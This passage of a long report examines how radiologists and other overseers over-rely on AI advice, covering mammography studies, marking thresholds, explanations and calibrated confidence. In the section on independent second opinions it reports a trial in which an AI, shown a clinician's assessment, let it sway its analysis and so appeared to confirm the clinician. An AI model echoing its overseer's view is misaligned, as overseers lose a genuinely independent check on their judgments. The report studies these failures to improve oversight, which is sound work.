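The first row may include mistakes that the radiologists would have made alone, while the second includes only correct readings that they changed after seeing the advice. First readings that were already wrong could not be counted in the second row, so the rate among correct first readings may have been higher than 33.9%. Pesapane and colleagues call these changes anchoring, but the radiologists gave too much weight to a later opinion, whereas anchoring on the first value would have kept them at their own reading.

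The study offers little evidence that judging first protected anyone, since the gap between 65 and 61 errors could easily be chance. Its results also contrast with those of the veterinary study, in which radiologists almost never revised their answers. Shifting an answer by one category may have seemed a minor change, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to reverse a yes-or-no answer. Nevertheless, Pesapane and colleagues suggest that a safer workflow may need an unaided first reading and a record of it. With that record, a hospital could at least see when advice had overturned a correct reading, which it can't see in a one-step workflow.

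Heatmaps appeared to halve both kinds of error. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an error with heatmaps were 0.56 times the odds without them when advice came first, and 0.61 times when it came second. The raw counts give ratios of about 0.38 and 0.41, so the adjustment removed part of the apparent benefit.

The heatmaps may not account for all of what remains. The radiologists always saw them last, when they were reading the same examinations for the third time and had already worked with an AI that was often wrong. Also, if the investigators changed the AI's category but kept its original heatmap, the two might not have matched, and a radiologist could have noticed. In a real AI error, both would come from the same faulty calculation. An experiment that randomized the order of the phases and used the AI's natural mistakes could settle both questions.

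When wrong advice came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of cases, compared with 30.0% for the two most experienced. With only two people in each group, personal habits could account for the difference. Half of the examinations showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a deployed system should be, so AuntMinnieEurope cautions against treating the figures as error rates for real screening.

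A revision can also be a sign of good oversight. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI, so this kind of change can come from looking at the image again. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI, which doesn't require another look.

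People may also challenge a first opinion more readily if they know a machine produced it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a human second reader followed either an AI or a human first reader. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

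### What judging first costs, and where it fits

The veterinary radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image in both workflows, but individual averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so a study of 19 people could have missed a real difference. Those who judged first still rated the AI's contribution to their speed lower, at 2.5 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.2 in the other group. They were also less willing to use such a tool at work (3.2 against 4.2), although that gap could be due to chance. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people rated the forced-engagement designs as more complex than immediate advice. The more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to which workflow catches errors.

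Several radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they already form a preliminary diagnosis before looking at the AI's output. For them, the extra work would mostly be writing that diagnosis down. One said of the AI, "If it flags the same area which I'm concerned about, then we're done." Stopping once the AI agrees saves time, but the radiologist and the AI could both have missed a second abnormality.

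As a compromise, Fogliato and colleagues propose showing the AI's output at once but asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they depart from it on a critical finding. This would take less effort than judging every case twice, but it would make disagreeing more work than agreeing, so a tired radiologist might accept a wrong flag to avoid explaining a disagreement. Asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements as well would reduce that incentive.

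The second opinion must also be independent of the first. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with clinicians, included a workflow in which the AI received the clinician's assessment along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyze the case before considering the assessment, but the paper reports signs that the assessment influenced its analysis anyway. When this happens, the AI will appear to confirm the clinician's answer. Designers can prevent this by having the system produce its answer before it receives the overseer's.

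Having the overseer judge first suits tasks in which the overseer has time, can reach an answer without the machine, and would do serious harm by accepting a wrong one. Reading mammograms meets all three conditions. A Patriot missile crew with ten seconds has no time for two judgments, though a crew with a minute might.

The clerk who releases bank payments could judge a random sample of them before seeing the filter's answers. If each independent judgment takes an extra 90 seconds, judging all 200 payments in a day this way adds five hours, while judging a tenth of them adds half an hour. This protects only the sampled payments, but the bank also learns how often the clerk's independent judgments differ from the filter's. If a full answer would take as long as the task itself, as when a programmer reviews a large change by an AI agent, the overseer could commit to a partial answer beforehand,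 such as a list of the files the change should touch.

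## What the system marks and leaves unmarked in medical images

Overseers have to interpret a system's output even when it marks nothing, as happens on many medical images. In computer-aided detection, software scores the suspicious regions of a scan and marks those that reach a threshold. Other aids rate the whole examination, for example with a BI-RADS category, and some do both. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammography software from Lunit that marked any location scoring at least 10 out of 100 and displayed the highest score for each breast below the images.

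An unmarked region may have scored 9 or 0, or it may contain a kind of tumor that the software detects badly. All of these look the same on the screen. Designers meant the marks to draw attention to places a reader might overlook, and readers are supposed to search the rest of the image as usual. But a missing mark is still evidence. If an aid fails to mark a share *q* of cancers and leaves a share *r* of harmless but suspicious-looking regions unmarked, then for such a region

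$$\text{odds of cancer with no mark} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{q}{r}.$$

If a system leaves 10% of cancers and 90% of cancer-free images unmarked, the absence of a mark cuts the odds of cancer to a ninth of what they were, so a reader can reasonably take some reassurance from it.

However, *q* varies between cancers. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without help. The aid they studied failed to mark 18% of the easier cancers and 73% of the difficult ones. With *r* still at 90%, a missing mark would cut the odds of an easier cancer to about a fifth of their previous value, but the odds of a difficult one only to about four-fifths, so it is weak evidence about the faint signs that leave a radiologist unsure.

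### Cancers that an older aid missed

That aid was R2 ImageChecker. In a British trial, 50 readers interpreted 180 cases with and without it, and their average performance did not differ significantly. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers do when the aid misses a cancer. They assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The aid had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong areas on 11 and nothing on the other nine. Twenty readers saw the cases with the aid's output, and 19 others later read them without it.

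| Correct decisions | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the aid marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Among the other cancers that the aid left unmarked, readers recalled 33% for further tests with the aid and 54% without it.

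Alberdi and colleagues planned the unaided study only after seeing the first results, so they could not assign readers at random. The aided readers recalled fewer patients in every row of the table, including those with correctly marked cancers, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance would probably explain only part of the result, since the gap was largest for unmarked cancers.

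Readers may have searched the unmarked mammograms less thoroughly, which would be an ordinary omission error. Alberdi and colleagues also suggest that some readers noticed a suspicious area but decided it was harmless because the aid had not marked it. Those readers would have been using the aid for diagnosis, which its makers had not designed it for. The aid placed about two marks on the average case, many of them false, so readers may have learned to give more attention to the absence of a mark than to a mark.

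Readers had instructions to examine the films before looking at the aid's output, but this evidently did not protect them. The aid missed two-thirds of the cancers, about twice its rate in the earlier trial, and not all the readers noticed that it was doing badly. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

Patient Care reports a smaller effect in another study of computer-aided detection. Doctors found 37.4% of the cancers the aid left unmarked when working without it and 30.1% when working with it. Their detection of marked cancers hardly changed.

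Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the original British trial and found that the aid helped some readers and hindered others, which could not be seen in the average. With the aid, the 44 less accurate readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, a gain of about 32 correct readings. The six most accurate readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones, a loss of about 13. The best readers had more room to decline, because they found 40% of the difficult cancers unaided, compared with 29% for the others. This evidence is tentative, because the cutoffs for these groups were chosen after the results were known. Readers who do exceptionally well in one session also tend to do worse in the next anyway, although Povyakalo and colleagues argue that this had little influence.

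### A wrong category for the whole examination

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond when a system suggests the wrong risk category. In the study, 27 radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

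| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that experience helped most when the AI suggested too high a category. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow such a suggestion than either of the two more experienced groups, the most experienced of which averaged more than 15 years of practice. Following it is a commission error that could send a healthy woman for unnecessary tests.

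These figures compare correct advice with wrong advice, and the experiment had no readings without advice. Some of the 12 mammograms might have been hard to rate anyway, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists does not measure how many errors the advice caused. The drop is still far larger than one would expect from difficulty alone.

Every examination gets a category, unlike a mark, so a system that shows only categories leaves no blank to interpret. But a low category doesn't show a radiologist who doubts it where to check. The interface in this experiment also offered a heatmap, and the radiologists still made these errors.

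### Where readers look when the AI misses a cancer

Eye tracking can help distinguish readers who fail to search from those who see something and dismiss it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of ten readers from the British breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and the same 60 with Lunit's software six weeks later. Forty of the cases were cancers, 14 of which the software had missed. The other 20 were healthy women, and the software had put false marks on the images of 14 of them.

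On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Sensitivity here means the share of cancers that readers recall, not *d′*. On the healthy cases with false marks, specificity, the share that readers correctly did not recall, rose from 21% to 39%.

False marks made readers less likely to recall a healthy woman, perhaps because the marks' low scores reassured them. In one case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when working alone, but only two did when the software showed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, an examination needed a score of 40 to count as positive.

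When readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed, they made 0.44 eye fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. On healthy cases with false marks, their fixations were slightly shorter (0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 without AI). Correct AI output did not change their fixations. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues' interpretation that readers searched the missed cancers less and reviewed the false marks more superficially.

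AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Over 25 seconds, the drop from 0.47 to 0.44 is less than one fixation. A reader could miss a cancer by failing to look once at the right spot, but an average over the whole image cannot show whether that happened. Because the drop is so small, many readers may have looked at the tumor and dismissed it.

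The readers always used the AI in the second round, and they recalled fewer of the women whom the AI had classified wrongly, both those with cancer and those without. A general shift toward recalling fewer women would produce this pattern. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found such a shift in a larger test, in which radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it.

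| | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, years earlier | 61% | 2% |
| Test without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Test with AI | 75% | 14% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists became more suspicious as they gradually sensed how common cancer was in the test, and that the AI, which was calibrated for ordinary screening, then made them less suspicious. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. The losses were greater among small invasive cancers than large ones.

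Part of the fall from 71% to 39% may therefore have corrected for suspicion that the test itself had raised. Radiologists in ordinary screening already recall few people, so the AI has less room to reduce recalls. But cancer is rare in screening, and Diagnostic Imaging (2025) cites the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe's warning that people miss more targets when the targets are rare.

Marks also help readers find cancers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading breast images from 150 women. AI support improved their overall accuracy, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the marks are right, but an unmarked cancer would be in the part that got less attention.

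### Boxes and permanent records

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) changed how the AI results were presented but kept the results the same. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the others, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in a corner of each image, and an experimenter read the result aloud. The experimenters chose these results themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

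In two of the sessions with AI, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file, and in another they said it would be deleted. In one of the two sessions where the result would be kept, a box also outlined the suspicious region on every image labeled "Abnormal".

| Errors when the AI was wrong | No AI | Result kept, no box | Result deleted, no box | Result kept, with box |
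|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (4 X-rays labeled "Normal") | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded scans ordered (8 X-rays labeled "Abnormal") | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

These radiologists saw an explicit statement that the image was normal, whereas the earlier readers inferred something from a blank. Boxes significantly reduced missed cancers, but the smaller drop in unneeded scans could be due to chance. The reduction in missed cancers is surprising because the X-rays on which the AI missed a cancer had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes made the abnormal images quicker to search, leaving radiologists with more attention for the others. Practice may explain the result better, since the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time.

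Deleting the AI result from the patient's file significantly reduced unneeded scans but not missed cancers. Radiologists may feel safer agreeing with a result that stays in the file, because overruling it leaves evidence that a lawyer could use if the AI turns out to be right. But without the AI results, nobody could later find out when the AI had misled a radiologist, so this finding does not show that hospitals should delete them.

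The analysis covered only five radiologists, so each figure for missed cancers is based on 20 readings. The difference between 33.0% and 20.7% is about two or three readings. The evidence that wrong labels caused errors is much stronger than the evidence that boxes or deletion prevented them.

### Why screening can still find more cancers

Results from large trials and deployments are much more favorable to AI support. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI marked suspicious findings and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains.

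*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI support was not substantially worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

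In PRAIM, a German deployment covering 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same number of women, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. But a meta-analysis of 13 studies and 1.03 million screens by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that AI support changed neither cancer detection nor recalls on average.

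These results are compatible with AI causing some radiologists to miss cancers. Let *s* be the share of cancers that the AI marks, *g* the increase in the share of marked cancers that radiologists find, and *l* the decrease for unmarked cancers. Then

$$\text{change in the share of cancers found} = s\,g - (1-s)\,l.$$

Suppose *l* is 32 percentage points, as in Taib and colleagues' study. The software marked 65% of the cancers in that test, so radiologists' detection rate for marked cancers would need to rise by at least 17 points to break even. If the AI marks 90% of cancers, a rise of about 3.6 points is enough.

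In a hypothetical group of 100,000 women, 600 have cancer. The AI marks 540 of the cancers, and radiologists find 32 more of these than they would have found alone, an increase of 6 percentage points. But among the 60 unmarked cancers, they miss 19 that they would have found alone. The program reports 13 more cancers found, and nobody can tell from that total that 19 women were worse off.

MASAI's result also can't be attributed to the marks alone, because the AI decided how many radiologists read each mammogram. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI results from the radiologists during the first readings so that the results couldn't influence them. A high AI score sent the examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that this worked better than the conventional approach, so a screening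 program can benefit from AI without showing marks to every reader.

### Where to set the marking threshold

With a lower threshold, the AI leaves fewer cancers unmarked but marks more healthy women. The following example assumes 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. Radiologists miss an extra 32% of the cancers the AI leaves unmarked, and its marks lead them to recall an extra 1% of the healthy women it marks. The first row uses the rates that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found for the AI alone at a threshold of 40, and the other rows are invented.

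| Threshold | Cancers without a mark | Extra cancers missed | Healthy women with a mark | Extra healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 6.1 | 390 | 4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.9 | 3,000 | 30 |
| Low | 3 | 1.0 | 6,000 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium prevents about four missed cancers but adds 26 unnecessary recalls, or about six for each missed cancer prevented. Lowering it from medium to low prevents only one more missed cancer and adds about 30 unnecessary recalls. The benefit of the low threshold may be even smaller, because readers who learn that the AI rarely leaves a cancer unmarked may search unmarked images even less.

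Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers reduce missed cancers without adding marks, because marks lengthen reading times. This would take a better algorithm, since lowering the threshold for marking catches more cancers only by adding marks. A lower threshold also works poorly for some diseases. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, a more cautious setting caught some of the missed diabetic eye disease with little extra work, but it caught little of the missed age-related macular degeneration and added much more work.

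A threshold that suits one clinic may not suit another. When British screening services tried Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold had to be recalibrated, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The radiologist Paola Clauser, whom Hall quotes, recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, since software updates can change its performance without radiologists noticing.

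Warnings can help at any threshold, but only if they are forceful. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found that telling people about the aid's drawbacks did not change their over-reliance on it, but a stronger warning with instructions reduced it.

Designers can also make a missing label less ambiguous. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that the AI in PRAIM labeled examinations only when it was confident that they were normal or suspicious, and made no prediction when it was unsure. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to search an unlabeled mammogram carefully. The remaining danger is a wrong "normal" label. To measure it, a clinic would need radiologists to read a sample of the examinations labeled normal without seeing the label.

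## Explanations and stated confidence

Many systems explain an output or state how likely it is to be right. Either can make overseers more willing to accept outputs, whether right or wrong. An explanation improves oversight only if it makes a wrong answer easier to detect.

Suppose the bank's fraud filter labels a payment "low risk" and adds the explanation "consistent with this customer's past payments". That explanation could appear beside a fraudulent payment as easily as beside an honest one, and the clerk has no quick way to test it. The explanation "no opening date on file for the recipient's account" would be less reassuring but more useful, because it shows the clerk what information the filter lacked and what to ask about on the phone.

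### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people over-rely on AI partly by choice. They weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, usually without being aware of doing so. The idea can be put as a simple rule. Let *e* be the overseer's estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong, *s* the share of wrong answers that a check would expose, *B* the benefit of catching one, and *C* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

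$$e \times s \times B > C.$$

An overseer might believe that 5% of answers are wrong, that a check would expose 80% of the errors, and that each one caught saves 100 minutes of later work. A check would then save four minutes on average, so the overseer skips it if it takes six. An explanation that cuts the check to two minutes makes it worthwhile. But if the explanation also convinces the overseer that only 1% of answers are wrong, the expected saving falls to 48 seconds, and the overseer skips the check again.

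Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. Solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking the highlighted path, but in a large maze, following the path to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier than searching for the way out.

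The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") described the same path, but people over-relied on the AI as much with them as with no explanation, presumably because tracing the directions through the maze was tedious. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw that version accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw it. Over-reliance also fell when the reward for a correct answer rose from one cent to 50 cents, which suggests that it is not simply a fixed bias.

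The account explains why people don't look at contrary evidence, but not why a busy person may look at it without taking it in, which is the second kind of failure that Parasuraman and Manzey described. The participants had only the mazes to attend to.

### Boxes, similar cases and heatmaps

The results in medicine are weaker. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a study in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. For some physicians, a box marked the part of the image that supported the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a similar X-ray from an earlier case.

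| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the image | Similar earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes spent less time considering the advice and followed it faster, whether it was right or wrong. One would expect this if the boxes made the advice more believable without making errors easier to see.

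The boxes could still be the better choice. By these figures, they would prevent 27 mistakes for each one they added if the AI were right 90% of the time. But with either form of explanation, about three-quarters of physicians' diagnoses were wrong when the AI was wrong. No group received the advice without an explanation, so the study can't show whether either form was better than giving the diagnosis alone.

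Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did include that comparison in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model, and some with a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

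| Change from the accuracy without AI (73.0%) | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2 points. This gain could be due to chance, but the study does not rule out a useful benefit.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To benefit from them, a clinician had to notice that the colored area lay on bone, know that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia, and work out that the model was using it as a sign of age. Even then, the clinician would know only that the prediction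 was unreliable and would still have to make the diagnosis.

Results from other trials are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In an experiment reported in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with AI predictions, and then only to 88.5% when a heatmap-like overlay was added. By contrast, heatmaps seemed to halve errors in Pesapane and colleagues' mammography study, but the radiologists in that study always saw them last.

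### Radiologists and written reasons

A language model can explain a diagnosis in words, which might be easier to assess than colors on an image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) reports a randomized experiment from late 2025 with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists typed a diagnosis rather than picking one from a list.

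A control group of 24 had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three forms:

- 24 saw a bare diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- 30 saw a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible conditions from most to least likely with a short justification for each.
- 23 saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

The model sometimes reached a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation, or a wrong diagnosis with a sound explanation, so Spitzer and colleagues reported these combinations separately. For the list of five, the figures below count only the top diagnosis.

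| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed a correct diagnosis, explanation correct | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, explanation correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
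| Followed a wrong diagnosis, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The third and fourth rows show radiologists' accuracy when the model was right, since following a correct diagnosis made them right too. When the model was wrong, radiologists who followed it were wrong, and those who rejected its diagnosis could still have typed another wrong one. Their accuracy on those cases was therefore at most about 70% with step-by-step reasoning, 69% to 75% with a bare diagnosis, and 20% to 37% with the list.

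Only the group with step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the radiologists without AI, and it beat the bare-diagnosis group by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as with a bare diagnosis (25.0% to 30.6%). They also followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning contained mistakes, so they either missed those mistakes or disregarded them.

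Part of the advantage must have come from the model's own accuracy, since it was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. The reasoning still came out ahead after a statistical adjustment for this difference. However, Spitzer and colleagues also analyzed only the cases on which the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in all three forms. In those cases the reasoning had no significant effect. Accuracy was 94.0% with it, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a bare diagnosis. These percentages are consistent with only eight cases, and accuracy was so high that the model was probably right on nearly all of them, so this comparison can't show much about catching errors either.

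The evidence that the list caused harm looks stronger. In three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, its second was correct, yet radiologists mostly chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the five named options looked like a complete set, which discouraged radiologists from thinking of others. Layton and colleagues had the same worry about showing pilots several routes. The cases the model got wrong varied with the form of its output, so the list's errors may also have been harder to spot.

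The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. They would have scored higher by accepting everything.

### Finding the mistake in a model's reasoning

Other experiments have asked people directly to find errors in step-by-step reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error.

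| Format | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Chose it as their favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |

Participants thought the subproblems made errors easiest to locate, but that format produced the most false alarms of the six. As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people's preferences were a poor predictor of their performance. But each participant judged each format on only one problem, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to about three people. The planted errors also differed somewhat between formats, because Lim and colleagues could add factual errors cleanly to only two of them.

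These solutions had about four steps, but people interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that real reasoning was long and repetitive. They lost track when the model went back to correct itself, and some opened a browser to check individual steps. A long explanation can therefore make checking as much work as doing the task. Highlighting may not solve the problem. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites work in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognize correct answers but also made wrong ones persuasive.

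Some errors are also much harder to see than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online participants one picture each, with a model's reasoning about whether the behavior in it was morally acceptable. They had altered most of the reasoning so that it left out an important step, contradicted itself or mentioned something that wasn't in the picture.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | *d′* |
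|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |

The last column applies the formula for sensitivity to Park and colleagues' percentages, with the first row as the false-alarm rate. By that measure, people were half as good at detecting a missing step as a contradiction. Readers can find a contradiction in the text, but they can notice a missing step only if they know what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating, so not every miss was necessarily a failure of attention.

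Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that six models produced by themselves. When Park and colleagues used models as checkers, the models often overlooked missing steps too. They caught 31% of them when asked a general question about errors, and 79% when the question listed the types of error to look for, with no more false alarms. Giving human overseers a similar checklist seems worth trying, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

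### What the mazes had that the X-rays lacked

A highlighted path through a maze lets a reader check the AI's answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, however the AI found it. A heatmap shows what influenced a model's diagnosis, but even a perfectly accurate one doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia. Written reasoning falls between the two. A reader can verify each step of an arithmetic solution, but a radiologist who reads that a mass "strongly suggests" melanoma has to judge that claim from experience.

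This difference also determines how much it matters that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Lim and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning is often unfaithful. This does no harm for the maze path, but it would defeat the purpose of an explanation meant to expose flaws in how a model reaches its answers, as in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

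The maze designers also made sure that every wrong answer had a visible flaw. A real system can give a wrong answer with an explanation that has no visible flaw, and an overseer who has learned to look for flaws may then be more confident in that answer than before. Finally, checking the path in a large maze took much less effort than solving it. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in many earlier experiments, checking the AI's answer took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking an AI's list of the ingredients in a photographed meal is about as much work as assessing the meal oneself.

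To get the same benefit elsewhere, designers could look for explanations that work like the maze path. A program that proposes a route could show the wind speeds that make it faster. A summary of a patient's history could link each statement to the sentence in the record that supports it. These links would quickly expose an unsupported statement, but not a relevant fact that the summary left out.

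### Confidence as a number

Overseers often can't check every answer, so they need to know which ones to check first. Stated confidence can help if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Suppose a system labels 100 answers "80% confident" but only 60 are correct. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and the overseer should expect 40 errors rather than 20. Suppose also that a check takes three minutes, exposes any error in the answer, and saves ten minutes when it finds one. A check would then save two minutes on average if the stated 20% chance of error were right, which is less than the time it takes, but it saves four at the actual 40%. An overseer who believes the label will skip all 100 checks, even though together they would have saved more time than they took.

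A common summary measure, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{stated confidence}_m - \text{share correct}_m\bigr|,$$

where *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* the total. If the same system also gave 300 answers at 90% confidence and 90% of them were right, its calibration error would be only five points. The average would hide the group that the overseer most needs to know about.

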